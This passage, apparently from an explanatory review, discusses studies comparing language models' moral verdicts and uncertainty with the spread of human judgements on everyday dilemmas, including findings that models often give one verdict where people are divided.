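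Random flips also make raw labels unreliable for very low cut-offs, because wrong clicks alone could give a soup recipe a 1% "chance" of harm. For severe harms, developers are better off using expert judgement and a written list of forbidden content than counting votes. The spread of ordinary raters' answers is more useful for milder cases, where the cut-off is nearer the middle.

### Are current models less certain where people are?

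Tests so far suggest that models often repeat one verdict even when people are divided. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. They asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The models came close to the human share when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, GPT models differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points, usually because they kept choosing the same verdict, most often "acceptable".

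A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly divided dilemma would miss the human split by 50 points. With only about 32 human verdicts per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right odds would miss by around 10 points by chance. A gap of 34 points is therefore large, though the models' verdicts were not completely fixed. The human split is also an imperfect standard, because Reddit commenters can read one another's verdicts before posting.

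Newer models may be more decisive than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas written to be ambiguous. For most developers, the newer models followed the moral rule at stake more firmly, whereas an earlier study had found a good deal of uncertainty. They also ran a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted the answers into "break the rule", "keep the rule" and "ambiguous". The best-aligned models from six developers matched the human category on only 7 to 13 of the 20.

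*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that judgements also vary little between models. Human annotators gave the same ethical label 88% of the time, and frontier models agreed with one another even more often. If a developer replaces a human panel with several such models, their near-unanimity may hide disagreement among people.

The models have some uncertainty of their own, and it indicates which of their verdicts are less stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions. Altering the story rarely changed a verdict that a model had given on every run, but often changed one that had varied between runs. Asking for a graded answer may reveal more than asking for yes or no. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), ten frontier models' ratings of 18 dilemmas covered the whole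 scale, and the dilemmas stayed in much the same order when the researchers changed the form of the question.

But models and people are mostly uncertain about different items. Bisharat and colleagues found almost no relationship between model and human uncertainty for cyberbullying (a correlation of 0.12), although the model made errors 1.9 times as often on comments where fewer than four of the five annotators agreed. Reiter and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would repeat its own label than of whether people would agree with that label. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) cites earlier work explaining why the usual measures of calibration miss this. These measures treat a model's confidence and the variation in human labels as the same thing, even though a model can be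 highly confident that people are split.

All these comparisons use the spread of judgements across different people. Testing whether models are less certain where the same person gives different answers at different times would require items that people have judged more than once. The kidney dilemmas would be a good place to start, because they include both easy pairs and pairs on which individuals often changed their answer.
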